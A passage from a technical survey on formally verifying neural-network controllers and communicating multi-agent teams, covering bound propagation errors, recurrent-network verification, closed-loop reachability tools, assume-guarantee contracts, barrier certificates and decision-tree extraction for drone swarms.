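$$x_1' - x_2' = \sqrt2\,\bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\bigr) \;\le\; \sqrt2\cdot\frac{1-x_2}{2} \;\le\; \sqrt2.$$

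The bound on x₁″ is therefore 1.5, while the true maximum is 1.

The cancellation shows that DeepPoly still tracks how the agents' numbers are related, so the extra 0.5 comes entirely from relaxing the ReLUs. Different slopes wouldn't help, because even the triangle relaxation allows 1.5. A looser bound after step two also makes the relaxation in step three looser.

| Steps | True maximum | Separate intervals at each step | DeepPoly with full backsubstitution |
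|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1.41 | 2.83 | 1.77 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 10 | 1 | 32 | 4.5 |
| 20 | 1 | 1,024 | 17.3 |

DeepPoly's bound eventually grows by about 14 percent per step, compared with 41 percent for separate intervals. The specification "neither number exceeds 1.6" holds at every step, but separate intervals can prove it for only one step and DeepPoly for only two.

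A well-designed verifier would simplify away the artificial ReLUs in this example, but it can't do that with the unstable ReLUs in a trained network.

### More agents

The same thing can happen faster in a larger team. Suppose four agents update their numbers as follows:

$$
\begin{aligned}
x_1' &= \tfrac12(x_1+x_2+x_3+x_4), & x_2' &= \tfrac12(x_1-x_2+x_3-x_4),\\
x_3' &= \tfrac12(x_1+x_2-x_3-x_4), & x_4' &= \tfrac12(x_1-x_2-x_3+x_4).
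\end{aligned}
$$

After two steps, every agent is back at its starting number. Separate intervals double in width at every step, so the bound after ten steps is 1,024, compared with 32 for two agents. With the same ReLU rewriting as before, DeepPoly's bound is 30.9, compared with 4.5 for two agents.

Communication doesn't always widen the bounds. When an agent takes a weighted sum of numbers with equal ranges, it multiplies the width of the interval by the sum of the weights' absolute values. This sum is 1.41 for the two agents and 2 for the four. If the agents averaged their numbers, it would be 1, and the intervals would never widen. If the two rotating agents also shrank their numbers by 30 percent at each step, it would be 0.99. A team is therefore much easier to bound if it dampens disturbances than if it passes them on undiminished.

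### Error growth in recurrent networks

Recurrent neural networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and feed their internal state back into the next step, provide some of the best measurements of this effect. When unrolled, they have much the same structure as a closed loop. Ryou, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, extended DeepPoly to LSTMs, a common type of recurrent network that multiplies some of its internal values together. They tested their verifier, PROVER, on digit classifiers that read each image in slices, with changes of up to 0.01 to every pixel:

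| Slices | Units per layer | Proved robust | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | 91% | 14.5 s |
| 4 | 64 | 93% | 27.0 s |
| 4 | 128 | 95% | 52.4 s |
| 7 | 32 | 63% | 32.1 s |

Making the network four times as wide increased the running time but didn't reduce the share of proofs that succeeded. Going from four slices to seven only about doubled the time, but far fewer proofs succeeded. Some of the drop may be because the seven-slice network is a different network and is less robust. But a second experiment points to accumulated error. When Ryou and colleagues allowed changes to only one slice at a time, they could prove robustness to larger changes in late slices than in early ones, because an error in the first slice passes through every later step.

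*Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement* (Lin and Hong, 2026) uses this asymmetry to decide where to split. The method ranks unstable neurons by their estimated influence on the output, then splits the most influential ones from the earliest time step to the latest, since tightening an early neuron's bounds also tightens the later bounds that depend on them. Lin and Hong limit the number of nested splits and report more proofs than with bounds alone.

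Another approach is to reduce the error at each step. *Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents DeepPrism, which builds on DeepPoly's backsubstitution and encloses each product inside an LSTM between two planes. DeepPrism chooses both planes together, whereas PROVER fits them separately. Attention also multiplies variables, so similar relaxations might help with agents that use attention to weight their messages.

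Long sequences are difficult for other kinds of bounds too. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation* (2025) bounds how sensitive a network's output is to changes in its input. On short sequences, its bounds are only about 1 percent above the highest sensitivity found by testing, but the paper describes getting tight bounds on long sequences as an inherent challenge.

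### Backsubstitution through many steps

In a control loop, the simplest remedy for wrapping is to substitute all the way back to the starting state. Rober and How tested this on a simulated robot that had to avoid two round obstacles for 52 steps. Its network had only 70 ReLUs, and its state had three variables: two for position and one for heading. They compared four methods on a computer with 32 gigabytes of memory:

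| Method | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Split the starting region into 648 boxes and analyse each step by step | proved safe | 540 s |
| Substitute back to the start at every step | out of memory after 40 steps | 390 s |
| Substitute back every ten steps, with boxes in between | not proved | 9.7 s |
| Use boxes, and substitute back only when one touches an obstacle | proved safe | 9.3 s |

The fixed schedule in the third row proved safety when Rober and How substituted back every eight steps, but failed with every other interval they tried between 6 and 24. The last method, which they call CARV, worked with every limit of eight steps or more. It needed no refinement until after step 35, because even a loose box proves a step safe if it stays clear of the obstacles.

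This saving may be smaller for a team. Five drones form ten pairs, and each pair has to stay apart while both drones' boxes are widening, so overlaps between boxes could start early and be frequent.

*TTT* (2024) chooses the schedule automatically, based on the available computing time. At the same error, it computed sets 20 to 70 percent faster than hand-tuned schedules did. Even so, *Polyhedral Enclosures* (2025), which describes a related method for nonlinear systems, calls scalability the key challenge for symbolic analysis.

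### Splitting the starting region

Splitting the set of starting states also tightens the bounds. In the rotation example, cutting both starting ranges in half gives four squares. DeepPoly's bound after two steps then falls from 1.5 to 1.25.

The number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of variables in the joint state. Rober and How divided each of the robot's two position variables into six parts and its heading into 18, which gave the 648 boxes. Over 52 steps, this required 33,696 set calculations and used all the available memory. Two such robots would need about 420,000 boxes at the same resolution, and five would need about 10<sup>14</sup>.

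A verifier can also split the states at later steps. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) presents CLIPPER, a branch-and-bound tool for control loops that does this. If CLIPPER splits the possible states at step 15, for example, it analyses the rest of the run separately for each part. On two benchmarks with 96 pieces, allowing later splits made the final set 1.4 and 1.7 times smaller than splitting only the starting region, but took 15 to 25 percent longer.

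### Shapes other than boxes

Wrapping happens in the rotation example because an upright box that contains a tilted square also contains points outside the square. A zonotope can tilt with the square, so it would represent the rotated square exactly.

The CLIPPER experiments suggest that this matters in practice. Akinwande and colleagues compared six tools on 12 problems from an annual competition for neural control systems, with between 2 and 12 state variables and horizons of 10 to 50 steps. Some of the specifications were false, and on those a tool only had to compute the reachable set. CLIPPER, which describes each set as a box, solved ten problems. CORA, which uses zonotopes, solved eight. These are five of the results:

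| Problem | State variables | Steps | CLIPPER | CORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unicycle | 4 | 50 | 79 s | 13 s |
| Navigation, first network | 4 | 30 | 865 s | 265 s |
| Navigation, second network | 4 | 30 | 106 s | 7 s |
| Attitude control | 6 | 30 | 3.5 s | not solved |
| Airplane | 12 | 20 | 15 s | not solved |

In the first three problems the vehicle turns, which rotates the set of possible states. Akinwande and colleagues think wrapping probably made CLIPPER slower there, because it had to split more to make up for its loose boxes. They attribute CORA's failures on the last two problems to a representation that needs more computing resources as the number of state variables and the size of the network grow.

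None of the tools solved the quadrotor problem, which has 12 state variables and 50 steps. Five drones with two position and two velocity variables each would have 20 state variables, before counting any messages. CROWN-Reach solved only four of the 12 problems, so the success of α,β-CROWN, which it builds on, doesn't automatically carry over from single networks to closed loops. Two older tools that encode the whole loop as a MILP supported only four problems, and on the unicycle they took 66 minutes and about four and a half hours.

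Taylor models, another option, describe a set with a polynomial plus an interval for the remaining error. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) uses them for a system's motion and uses linear bounds for its neural controller, alternating between the two at each control step. To stop the error intervals from building up, a verifier can periodically replace the description with a new one that it can again carry forward symbolically, a technique called shrink wrapping. But *Verification of Autonomous Systems with Optimal Controllers* (2026) warns that the error in the new description rises dramatically when there are many variables. The paper therefore treats a system's physical and digital variables separately.

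*Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) uses hybrid zonotopes, which can represent a ReLU exactly, but the complexity of the set grows in proportion to the number of unstable ReLUs across all time steps. The method can limit this complexity by using triangle relaxations for some of the ReLUs, which brings back part of the error.

### Training agents for tighter bounds

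Developers can also train the networks to be easier to bound, as they already do with some image classifiers. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2021) lists training for faster or tighter analysis of control loops as future work, along with the problem of errors accumulating over many steps.

For a team, such training could aim to reduce the number of unstable ReLUs and to make updates shrink differences between states, as in the rotation with 30 percent damping. Shrinking differences may conflict with the purpose of communicating. A collision warning is useful because a small change in one drone's observation can make another drone turn sharply. A team trained to dampen every such reaction might be easy to verify but slow to avoid a crash.

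## Multi-agent systems that have been verified directly

A verifier can check several trained networks at once without replacing any of them, but the published examples are small. Hosseini and colleagues checked properties of teams of up to four agents, with 16 hidden units per agent. The agents observed one another's positions but sent no messages.

### Two aircraft with learned perception

In 2020, Akintunde and colleagues presented what they describe as the first treatment of strategic properties in multi-agent systems with neural components. Their running example has two aircraft, each with its own collision-avoidance networks.

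1. Each pilot chooses an acceleration that the current advisory permits.
2. The aircraft change their climb rates, and the environment updates the rest of the encounter.
3. Each aircraft's networks observe the new situation and issue the next advisory.

Only the third step uses neural networks. They receive the aircraft's own state and the state of the environment, but no messages.

The verification is tractable because every part is piecewise linear and the horizon is fixed. Akintunde and colleagues translate the networks, the rules and the motion into mixed-integer linear programs, and prove that the translation is sound and complete. The method can't verify properties without a time limit, and it has to approximate any motion that isn't piecewise linear. A pilot's strategy also depends only on the aircraft's current state.

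In their notation, the property that one pilot can ensure safety after k steps is

$$\langle\!\langle \text{own} \rangle\!\rangle X^k\, \text{safe}.$$

This covers only step k, so the aircraft could come too close earlier. Proving the property separately for k = 1 and k = 2 doesn't fix this. The pilot might have to climb to be safe after one second and descend to be safe after two, and no single plan would then achieve both. The specification language can express the stronger requirement by nesting:

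$$\langle\!\langle \text{own} \rangle\!\rangle X\,\bigl(\text{safe} \ \text{ and } \ \langle\!\langle \text{own} \rangle\!\rangle X\, \text{safe}\bigr).$$

Now the first choice must lead to a safe state from which the pilot can reach another safe state.

The encoding has to cover every response to a choice, as with the branching futures described earlier. If each pilot had three possible accelerations, there would be nine combinations each second and 6,561 possible sequences after four seconds.

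*Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (2024) extends this kind of model to teams of any size by reducing the verification question to one about a bounded number of agents.

#### One neural aircraft and a fixed intruder

The same group also analysed a simpler encounter, in which only one aircraft has networks and the intruder flies level. The system has nine networks, one for each possible previous advisory, and each network has five hidden layers of 20 ReLUs. The pilot has up to three possible accelerations at each step. The researchers asked whether the aircraft would be more than 100 feet above or below the intruder after each of the first ten seconds.

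If the aircraft starts descending at 19.5 feet per second, it stays outside the 100-foot band. For an initial descent rate of 22.5 feet per second, the solver found a counterexample after three seconds. The networks advise a climb every time and the pilot accelerates upwards at a quarter of *g*, but the vertical separation still falls to 97.7 feet. This violates the specification, although it isn't a near-collision, because the aircraft are still 22 seconds away from losing horizontal separation.

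#### Why grids can give loose bounds

The group tried two ways of encoding the pilot's choices. One puts all the choices into a single program, and the other creates a separate program for each sequence of choices. The single program was generally faster for the aircraft, because the bounds on the aircraft's state stayed tight even after ten steps.

The opposite happened in a test where an agent crosses a 3-by-3 grid of slippery ice. The encoding uses nine numbers, one per tile, and the number for the agent's current tile is 1 while the others are 0. From the middle tile, an agent that tries to move down may slip left or right instead. Each of the three possible tiles therefore gets a range from 0 to 1:

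| | Left tile | Right tile | Bottom tile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent slips left | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent slips right | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Agent moves down | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Separate bounds | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |

The bounds also allow the agent to be on all three tiles at once, or on none. Feeding these bounds into the network makes the bounds for the next step even looser. With separate programs, the verifier had the exact tile after each sequence of moves, and it proved safety much faster for horizons of six steps or more. The same problem could arise with drones that move between grid cells if the verifier encodes their positions this way.

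### Agents with memory

Hosseini and colleagues study agents with recurrent networks. Their memory complicates unrolling, because an agent's tenth action may depend on all ten observations. If a verifier rebuilt the memory from the beginning at every step, it would need 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 copies of the network for ten steps. Hosseini and colleagues instead treat the memory as a set of variables that each step passes to the next, so ten copies are enough.

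Their tool first tries to prove a property with bounds alone. If this fails, it builds a mixed-integer program and uses the bounds to fix as many ReLUs as possible before the search starts. They illustrate both stages with a small recurrent network. At every step it receives two new inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, and computes

$$
\begin{aligned}
y_1 &= \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1),\\
y_2 &= \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2),\\
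z_t &= \mathrm{ReLU}(z_{t-1} + y_1 - y_2),
\end{aligned}
$$

starting from z₀ = 0. The aim is to prove that z never exceeds 2 in the first three steps.

y₁ is never larger than y₂, because x₂ − x₁ can't exceed x₁ + x₂, so the memory z stays at 0. Separate intervals lose this relationship. They allow y₁ to be 1 while y₂ is 0, so the upper bound on z grows by 1 per step, to 1, 2 and 3, and the proof fails at the third step. The mixed-integer program keeps the relationship and proves the property. It also needs no yes-or-no variable for y₂, since the bounds show that x₁ + x₂ is never negative and the ReLU is always active.

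#### How much the bounds help

Hosseini and colleagues measured the benefit on a simulated lunar lander in changing wind. Its network has two recurrent layers of 32 units, and the properties limit the lander's tilt after a given number of steps. The ranges below cover three different limits, and each query had 10,000 seconds, or just under three hours:

| Steps | Older unrolling method | Mixed-integer program alone | Bounds first, then the program |
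|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 414–440 s | 26–29 s | 0.2–15 s |
| 5 | 7,972–8,649 s | 78–84 s | 50–56 s |
| 8 | timed out | 336–394 s | 193–287 s |
| 10 | timed out | 1,392–2,241 s | 396–553 s |

Hosseini and colleagues describe the speedup over the previous best method, the mixed-integer program alone, as around an order of magnitude at longer horizons. But their figures for nine and ten steps show a speedup of only about two to four times.

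Bounds alone settled the first two steps and one of the three cases at step three, but nothing after that. From step four to step ten, the time for the combined method grew by about 50 percent per step. This is much slower than the tripling in the 2018 pendulum experiment, but it is still exponential. If this growth continued, 20 steps would take about six to nine hours, and a 200-step episode would be infeasible.

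### The two- and four-agent experiment

The team experiment uses a task called Simple Spread, in which agents move around a plane and try to cover a set of landmarks without colliding. There are as many landmarks as agents. The set-up was:

- two or four agents, each starting anywhere in a square from −1 to 1 in both directions;
- two recurrent layers of eight units per agent, followed by a linear layer;
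- five actions, namely moving left, right, up or down, or doing nothing;
- observations that contain the positions of all agents and landmarks.

Both properties concern only the first agent. Call it "home" when its horizontal and vertical distances from some landmark add up to at most 0.1. For each t from 0 to 9, Hosseini and colleagues checked

$$
\begin{aligned}
\xi_t &= \text{always within } t \text{ steps, eventually within } t \text{ steps, home},\\
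\chi_t &= \text{eventually within } t \text{ steps, always within } t \text{ steps, home}.
\end{aligned}
$$

The first formula requires the agent to keep returning to a landmark. The second requires it to reach one and stay there for a while. Each formula has one time limit inside another, so with t = 9 it can depend on states up to 18 steps ahead.

Every case required solving the mixed-integer program. Hosseini and colleagues plot the times on a logarithmic scale instead of listing them, and report that they grow almost exponentially with t. The time limit was again 10,000 seconds per query.

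#### A problem with the reported results

According to Hosseini and colleagues, χ<sub>t</sub> holds for both teams and ξ<sub>t</sub> fails. These results can't be right as labelled, because χ<sub>t</sub> implies ξ<sub>t</sub>. If the agent reaches a landmark within t steps and then stays for t steps, then at every moment in the first t steps it is either at the landmark or will reach it within t steps, so ξ<sub>t</sub> holds too.

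The two names were probably swapped. The paper describes the "reach and remain" property first and the "keep returning" property second, but gives their formulas in the opposite order. If the results follow the order of the descriptions, the first agent keeps returning to landmarks but doesn't reliably stay at one, which is at least logically possible.

#### What the experiment covers

This is a joint verification problem even though the properties refer to only one agent. The first agent observes every agent's position and the others react to it, so the solver has to include all the networks. Neither property covers collision avoidance, although it is part of the task.

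The networks are also tiny. Four agents have 64 hidden units in total, about a fifth as many as one ACAS Xu network. Over 18 steps that comes to 1,152 units, while five ACAS Xu-sized agents over ten steps would have 15,000 ReLUs.

Each agent in this team already observes every agent's position, so a message about position would add nothing. Messages would matter only if they carried information the other agents can't observe, such as an agent's memory or planned actions, and the experiment doesn't test that case.

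### Proofs without a time limit

The same tool can sometimes prove or disprove properties that have no time limit, although no algorithm can do so for all of them. All of these tests had only one agent.

To prove that a system stays safe forever, the tool looks for an inductive invariant, which is a set of states that includes every starting state and that no step can leave. If every state in the set is safe, the system can never become unsafe. Hosseini and colleagues can build this set up from the starting states, as Akintunde and colleagues do, but they can also start with every state the system could conceivably be in, apply one step to all of them, and keep only the results. If only safe states remain after a few rounds of this, the tool just has to check the first few steps separately.

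The test system was a cart that balances a pole. For a network with two recurrent layers of 16 units, the tool proved all four versions of the property in 5 to 12 seconds each. For a network with the same 32 units in one layer, it timed out on two of the four versions. As printed, the property limits the pole's tilt in only one direction, so a pole that fell the other way could still satisfy it.

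#### Finding loops

To disprove that a system eventually reaches its goal, the tool searches for a path that returns to an earlier state without having reached the goal. The system can then repeat this loop forever. The search has to be exact, because an over-approximation may contain loops that the real system can't follow.

The procedure printed in the paper reports a loop whenever some state is possible both after t steps and after fewer steps, even if the two paths begin in different places. A correct version would require a single path to visit the same state twice. For example, a counter might start anywhere from 0 to 1 and increase by 1 at each step. The value 1 is possible both at the start and after one step, so the procedure would wrongly report that the counter may never reach 10, although every path reaches 10 within ten steps and none repeats a value. The two- and four-agent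 results don't depend on this procedure.

### Checking a team in pairs

A verifier can handle larger teams if it avoids analysing all the agents jointly. Dong and colleagues (2024) compute the relative positions from which a pair of agents could collide, and report results for up to ten agents. The number of pairs grows with the square of the team's size instead of exponentially, so ten agents form 45 pairs. Gates and colleagues (2023) work forwards from a multi-agent system's starting states to compute which states it can reach.

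The earlier example of two drones on a line shows why relative positions help. Only the gap between the drones matters, and at each step it becomes the smaller of its current value and 1. If a gap of 0.4 or less counts as a collision, the next gap can be a collision only if the current one already is, so working backwards finds no further unsafe gaps.

Communication can break this argument. Suppose a third drone can send messages that bring the pair up to 0.2 closer at every step. If the verifier considers only the pair and allows any message from outside, the unsafe gaps are:

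| Steps before the collision | Unsafe gaps |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 or less |
| 1 | 0.6 or less |
| 2 | 0.8 or less |
| 3 | every gap |

The pair can no longer be proved safe from any starting position for three steps or more. The third drone might never send three such messages in a row, but the verifier can't prove this without including that drone's network, and possibly the networks of the drones that send it messages.

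### Graph neural networks

Learned messages are part of the computation in a graph neural network, in which every node of a graph combines its own values with those of its neighbours. Hojny and colleagues (2024) and Liu, Lu and Kwiatkowska (2025) have worked on verifiers for such networks. One simple form of message passing is

$$h_i^{(r+1)} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Bigl(A\,h_i^{(r)} + B \sum_{j \in N(i)} h_j^{(r)}\Bigr),$$

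where h<sub>i</sub><sup>(r)</sup> is the list of numbers at node i after r rounds, N(i) is the set of its neighbours, and training has set the weights A and B.

If the graph is fixed, this is an ordinary ReLU network with an unusual pattern of connections, so exact solvers can handle it. If the links can change, a specification can limit the number of changes, which greatly reduces the number of graphs to consider. Ten nodes have 45 possible links and so about 3.5 × 10<sup>13</sup> possible graphs, but only 1,036 of these differ from a given graph by two links or fewer.

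Each node's output depends on only part of the graph, so a verifier checking that output can ignore the rest. With two rounds and at most three neighbours per node, the verifier has to consider at most ten nodes, however large the graph is.

A team of drones loses this advantage over time, because the drones send new messages after every move. In a connected team of five, no two drones are more than four links apart, so with one round of messages per step, any drone can influence any other after four steps.

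A graph classifier also makes only one prediction per graph. Its output doesn't affect later inputs, so the verifier doesn't have to model an environment or account for errors that build up in a closed loop. Verifying a classifier on a graph with many nodes therefore wouldn't show that the verifier could handle as many drones.

### Learned messages and text

One search of a preprint archive for work on verifying learned communication returned three papers, but no direct proof about a team of communicating networks. The search was too narrow to rule one out. In one of the three papers, Farooq and Iqbal describe their work as the first end-to-end framework for verifying learned communication policies through simplified models. If they are right that even this indirect approach was new in 2026, direct proofs are probably rare.

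The search did not cover language-model agents that exchange text. Such agents would be much harder to verify than the drones, whose messages are single codes from a list of 128. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10<sup>94</sup> possible 20-token messages. The language models themselves would also be hard to verify, since verification is already difficult for much smaller transformers. It would be difficult, too, to specify which sentences count as a warning or a promise.

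The examples above each cover some of what a communicating team needs, but none combines several agents, many time steps and learned messages:

| Work | Agents | Time steps | How the agents affect one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akintunde and colleagues | 2 aircraft | a fixed number, k | through the environment |
| Hosseini and colleagues | 2 or 4 | up to 18 | by observing positions |
| Dong and colleagues | up to 10, in pairs | several | through relative positions |
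| Graph neural network verifiers | nodes of one graph | a single prediction | through learned messages |

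## Verifying agents separately or replacing their networks with simpler models

Verifiers that analyse a whole team jointly have so far handled at most four small agents. To verify larger teams, researchers usually split the proof into parts that involve only one or two agents, or replace the networks with models that are easier to check. Both approaches work for much larger teams, but some of the resulting guarantees are weaker than they sound.

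### Assume-guarantee reasoning

In an assume-guarantee proof, a verifier checks each agent on its own, assuming that the messages it receives obey a contract. It must then also prove that the senders keep to the contract. *Learning-based Formal Synthesis of Cooperative Multi-agent Systems* (2017) writes the basic claim as a triple

$$\langle A \rangle \; M \; \langle P \rangle,$$

which holds if every system that contains the component M and satisfies the assumption A also satisfies the property P.

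For two agents that exchange messages, the proof goes as follows.

1. Choose a contract for each agent's messages.
2. Prove that agent 1 behaves correctly and keeps its own contract, whatever it receives, as long as agent 2's messages obey theirs.
3. Prove the same for agent 2.
4. Show that the two local guarantees together imply the property of the team.

Steps 2 and 3 can each assume what the other proves if every message depends only on earlier ones. For example, suppose both agents start by sending 0 and then always repeat the last message they received. If all messages so far were 0, the next ones must be 0 too, so by induction every message is 0. But if each agent copied what the other was sending at the same instant, both could send 1, and each local check would still succeed.

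Checking agents separately can make the verification problem much smaller. Five drones with networks the size of ACAS Xu's form a joint problem of 15,000 ReLUs over ten steps. If every step preserves the contract, the verifier needs to check only one step of one drone at a time, which involves 300 ReLUs. Drones with identical networks and contracts need only one check between them. However, this check must cover every state and message the contract allows, and a larger input region usually makes more ReLUs unstable.

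### What a loose contract loses

Suppose agent A is at a position p between 0 and 1 and sends p to agent B, which moves to p + 2. The gap between them is always 2.

Now suppose the contract says only that the message m lies between 0 and 1. The verifier knows that A is somewhere between 0 and 1 and that B will be somewhere between 2 and 3, so it can prove only that the gap is at least 1. The worst case combines A at 1 with a message of 0, which A would never send from there. Tighter contracts give better results:

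| Contract for the message m | Gap the verifier can prove |
|---|---|
| m is between 0 and 1 | at least 1 |
| m is between 0 and 1, and within 0.25 of p | at least 1.75 |
| m equals p | exactly 2 |

If the specification requires a gap of 1.5, the first contract produces a false alarm. The other two avoid it by relating the message to the sender's position, but the verifier then has to include that position when it checks B. The last contract is the same equation that connects the agents in a joint encoding. In a real team, a contract tight enough to prove the property may therefore bring back much of the joint problem.

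*Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) describes finding suitable assumptions and guarantees as the main challenge of the method. Tools can sometimes learn the assumptions, using a technique first developed for finite-state systems. Learned messages make the task harder because nobody chose what they mean. A verifier could work out which observations make a drone send code 57 and use that set as the contract, but the set may have a complicated shape, and the verifier would have to do the same for the other 127 codes.

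### Contracts for learned teams

*Assume/Guarantee Contracts for the Compositional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Heterogeneous Teams* (Klukas and Neary, 2026) uses contracts to divide a task among agents with different abilities. In its main example, a knight, a king and a rook move as in chess and press coloured plates to open gates so the king can reach a throne. Each press is a separate subtask. Its contract sets a time limit and a probability of success that the agent must achieve from every state in which the subtask might begin.

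Klukas and Neary prove that if each agent satisfies its own contract, the team satisfies the combined contract. For example, if a plan has six subtasks and each succeeds with probability at least 0.97, the whole plan succeeds with probability at least 0.97<sup>6</sup>, or about 83 percent.

The proof is short because the framework assumes that only one subtask runs at a time and that idle agents don't interfere with the active ones. Drones that all move and send messages at every step would violate both assumptions.

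In three benchmarks with five training runs each, the teams completed the task in every final evaluation episode. But Klukas and Neary estimate each agent's probability of success by running it many times, and note that these estimates are "not certified lower bounds". An agent can have a high average success rate and still always fail from a particular starting state. The agents also chose their actions from learned tables rather than neural networks, so the experiments did not require verifying a network.

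### Proofs for any number of identical agents

Parameterised verification seeks a single proof that a property holds for teams of every size, when all agents are copies of one template. Kouvaros (2023) summarises his research group's work on this problem in *Towards Formal Verification of Neuro-symbolic Multi-agent Systems*. Most of that work relies on finding a cutoff, a number of agents such that checking teams up to that size determines whether the property holds for all larger teams.

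The cutoff can be small. *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems* (2013) considers a class of systems in which agents can take turns to act. For many properties of these systems, checking as many agents as the property mentions is enough. The rule "no two robots are ever in the dock together" mentions two robots, so a check with two would settle it for a swarm of any size.

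Some systems have no cutoff, and the general problem is undecidable. Kouvaros reports that these systems often have impractical cyclic behaviour, where the number of possible repetitions depends on the exact number of agents. His group's tool, MCMAS-P, has verified gathering and foraging algorithms for robot swarms of any size, but these robots follow hand-written rules. In 2023, Kouvaros listed verifying teams of unlimited size with neural networks as future work.

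#### Neural agents in a team of any size

Kouvaros and two colleagues took this step a year later in *Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems*. To check a property of two agents, their method models those two individually and represents all the others by a single "zero-one" agent. This agent records which states at least one of the others occupies, but not how many occupy each.

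They tested the method on a colony of agents that can each guard or rest. Each agent has at most four health points. An agent loses two points by guarding and regains one by resting if another agent is guarding. If no agent guards, every agent loses three. Each agent's network takes only that agent's health as input and has two hidden layers of four ReLUs.

The tool first checked whether two agents have some way to stay alive for a given number of steps. A colony of two is enough for two steps, but three, four or five steps require at least three members. These results also hold for every larger colony. A direct check of a colony of six for four steps timed out after an hour. The stronger property that the agents survive whatever they choose to do fails after one step, because they might all rest.

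This method would be difficult to apply to Farooq and Iqbal's drones. An agent in the model can tell which actions the others took, but not who took them or how many did. If a message counted as an action, a drone would know that somebody had sent code 57 without knowing whether the sender was nearby. The number of possible sets of occupied states would also be a problem. A guard has at most 15 states, so the zero-one agent has at most 32,767 non-empty sets to consider. With the drones' 460,800 states, the number of sets would have about 139,000 digits, although a real team could reach only some of them.

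### Learned safety certificates

A safety certificate is a function that shows that a controller keeps a system out of danger. For robots, the usual kind is a control barrier function h, which is negative in every unsafe state. If the system starts with h at zero or above, it remains safe as long as the controller always ensures that

$$\dot h \ge -\alpha h,$$

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive constant. This lets h fall, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero, so it never becomes negative.

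For example, if a drone must stay at least 1 metre from a wall, h can be its distance from the wall in metres, minus 1. With α = 2 per second, the drone may approach the wall at up to 4 metres per second when it is 3 metres away, but at no more than 0.2 metres per second when it is 1.1 metres away.

The condition applies to one moment at a time, so a verifier doesn't have to unroll the system over many steps. This avoids the accumulated errors that make long horizons hard for DeepPoly.

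#### One certificate for a whole team

Zhang, So and colleagues (2024) extend barrier functions to teams in *GCBF+*. Every agent uses the same function, which takes the agent's state and those of its neighbours. They prove that teams of any size remain safe if the function satisfies the barrier condition in every possible neighbourhood and is negative whenever an agent is unsafe. The function must also ignore neighbours at the edge of an agent's sensing range, so that its value doesn't jump when one enters or leaves. *Deep Equivariant Multi-Agent Control Barrier Functions* (2025) also divides a team's safety into the safety of each agent's neighbourhood.

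Zhang and colleagues used graph neural networks to train the function and the controller together on teams of eight agents, then tested them on teams of more than 1,000. The theorem explains why such an increase in size could be safe, but they haven't proved that the trained network meets its conditions. Training penalises violations only at sampled states, which leaves the states in between unchecked. Zhang and colleagues also support the rule about distant neighbours with measurements from simulated flights rather than a proof.

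In principle, a verifier could check the trained network. The problem would include an agent, its neighbours and their neighbours, because the rate of change of h depends on how the neighbours move, and their movement depends on their own neighbours. This is a large problem for an exact solver, but its size doesn't depend on the number of agents in the team.

#### Which certificates have formal proofs

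Researchers have formally verified learned barrier functions for single systems. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) uses linear bounds related to DeepPoly's, and *Extracting Forward Invariant Sets from Neural Network-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) presents an algorithm that certifies shallow ReLU networks.

Bhave and Khound (2026), in *Transferable Neural CBFs via Generalized Closure*, note that the formally verified barriers they review each apply to one fixed arrangement of obstacles, and confirm that learned certificates like GCBF+ are not verified. They want a barrier that works for any arrangement, so they describe the vehicle's state relative to one obstacle and prove that a barrier valid in these coordinates is valid for every obstacle.

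This works only if the coordinates contain enough information to predict how they will change. For example, an aircraft rising towards an obstacle can slow down only by cutting its thrust and letting gravity act, while one descending towards it can use its engines. A barrier based on the distance and speed but not the direction of the obstacle can't distinguish these cases. In Bhave and Khound's simulations, aircraft with such barriers flew into obstacles.

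Even with suitable coordinates, they checked the trained network only on samples, and they call the result a statistical estimate rather than a proof.

| Work | What the certificate is meant to cover | Check of the trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | teams of any size | training and tests on sampled states |
| Bhave and Khound | one vehicle, any arrangement of round obstacles | statistical |
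| *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* | one system in a fixed environment | formal |
| *Extracting Forward Invariant Sets from Neural Network-Based Control Barrier Functions* | one system | formal |

### Replacing networks with decision trees

Farooq and Iqbal use a four-stage method that keeps the team but replaces its neural networks with decision trees. A decision tree chooses an action by checking a series of conditions, such as whether the nearest target is within two cells. Model checkers can handle these conditions far more easily than a neural network's weights.

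1. **Describe the situation.** Farooq and Iqbal define 50 features for the trees to use, such as the distance to the nearest target and the codes a drone has received.
2. **Copy the network.** An algorithm builds a tree for each drone from 100,000 examples of what its network did in 1,000 simulated episodes.
3. **Build a finite model.** A program translates the trees into the language of PRISM, a model checker for systems with random behaviour. It turns every question into whole-number arithmetic, so "distance at most 3.5" becomes "squared distance at most 12".
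4. **Check the properties.** PRISM calculates the probability of each property. For collisions, it checks the drones in pairs.

The probabilities in the model come from the drones' random starting cells and from possible mistakes in the trees, since the world isn't random. If a branch of the tree matched the network in 94 percent of test cases, the model uses that branch's action 94 percent of the time and otherwise picks another action at random.

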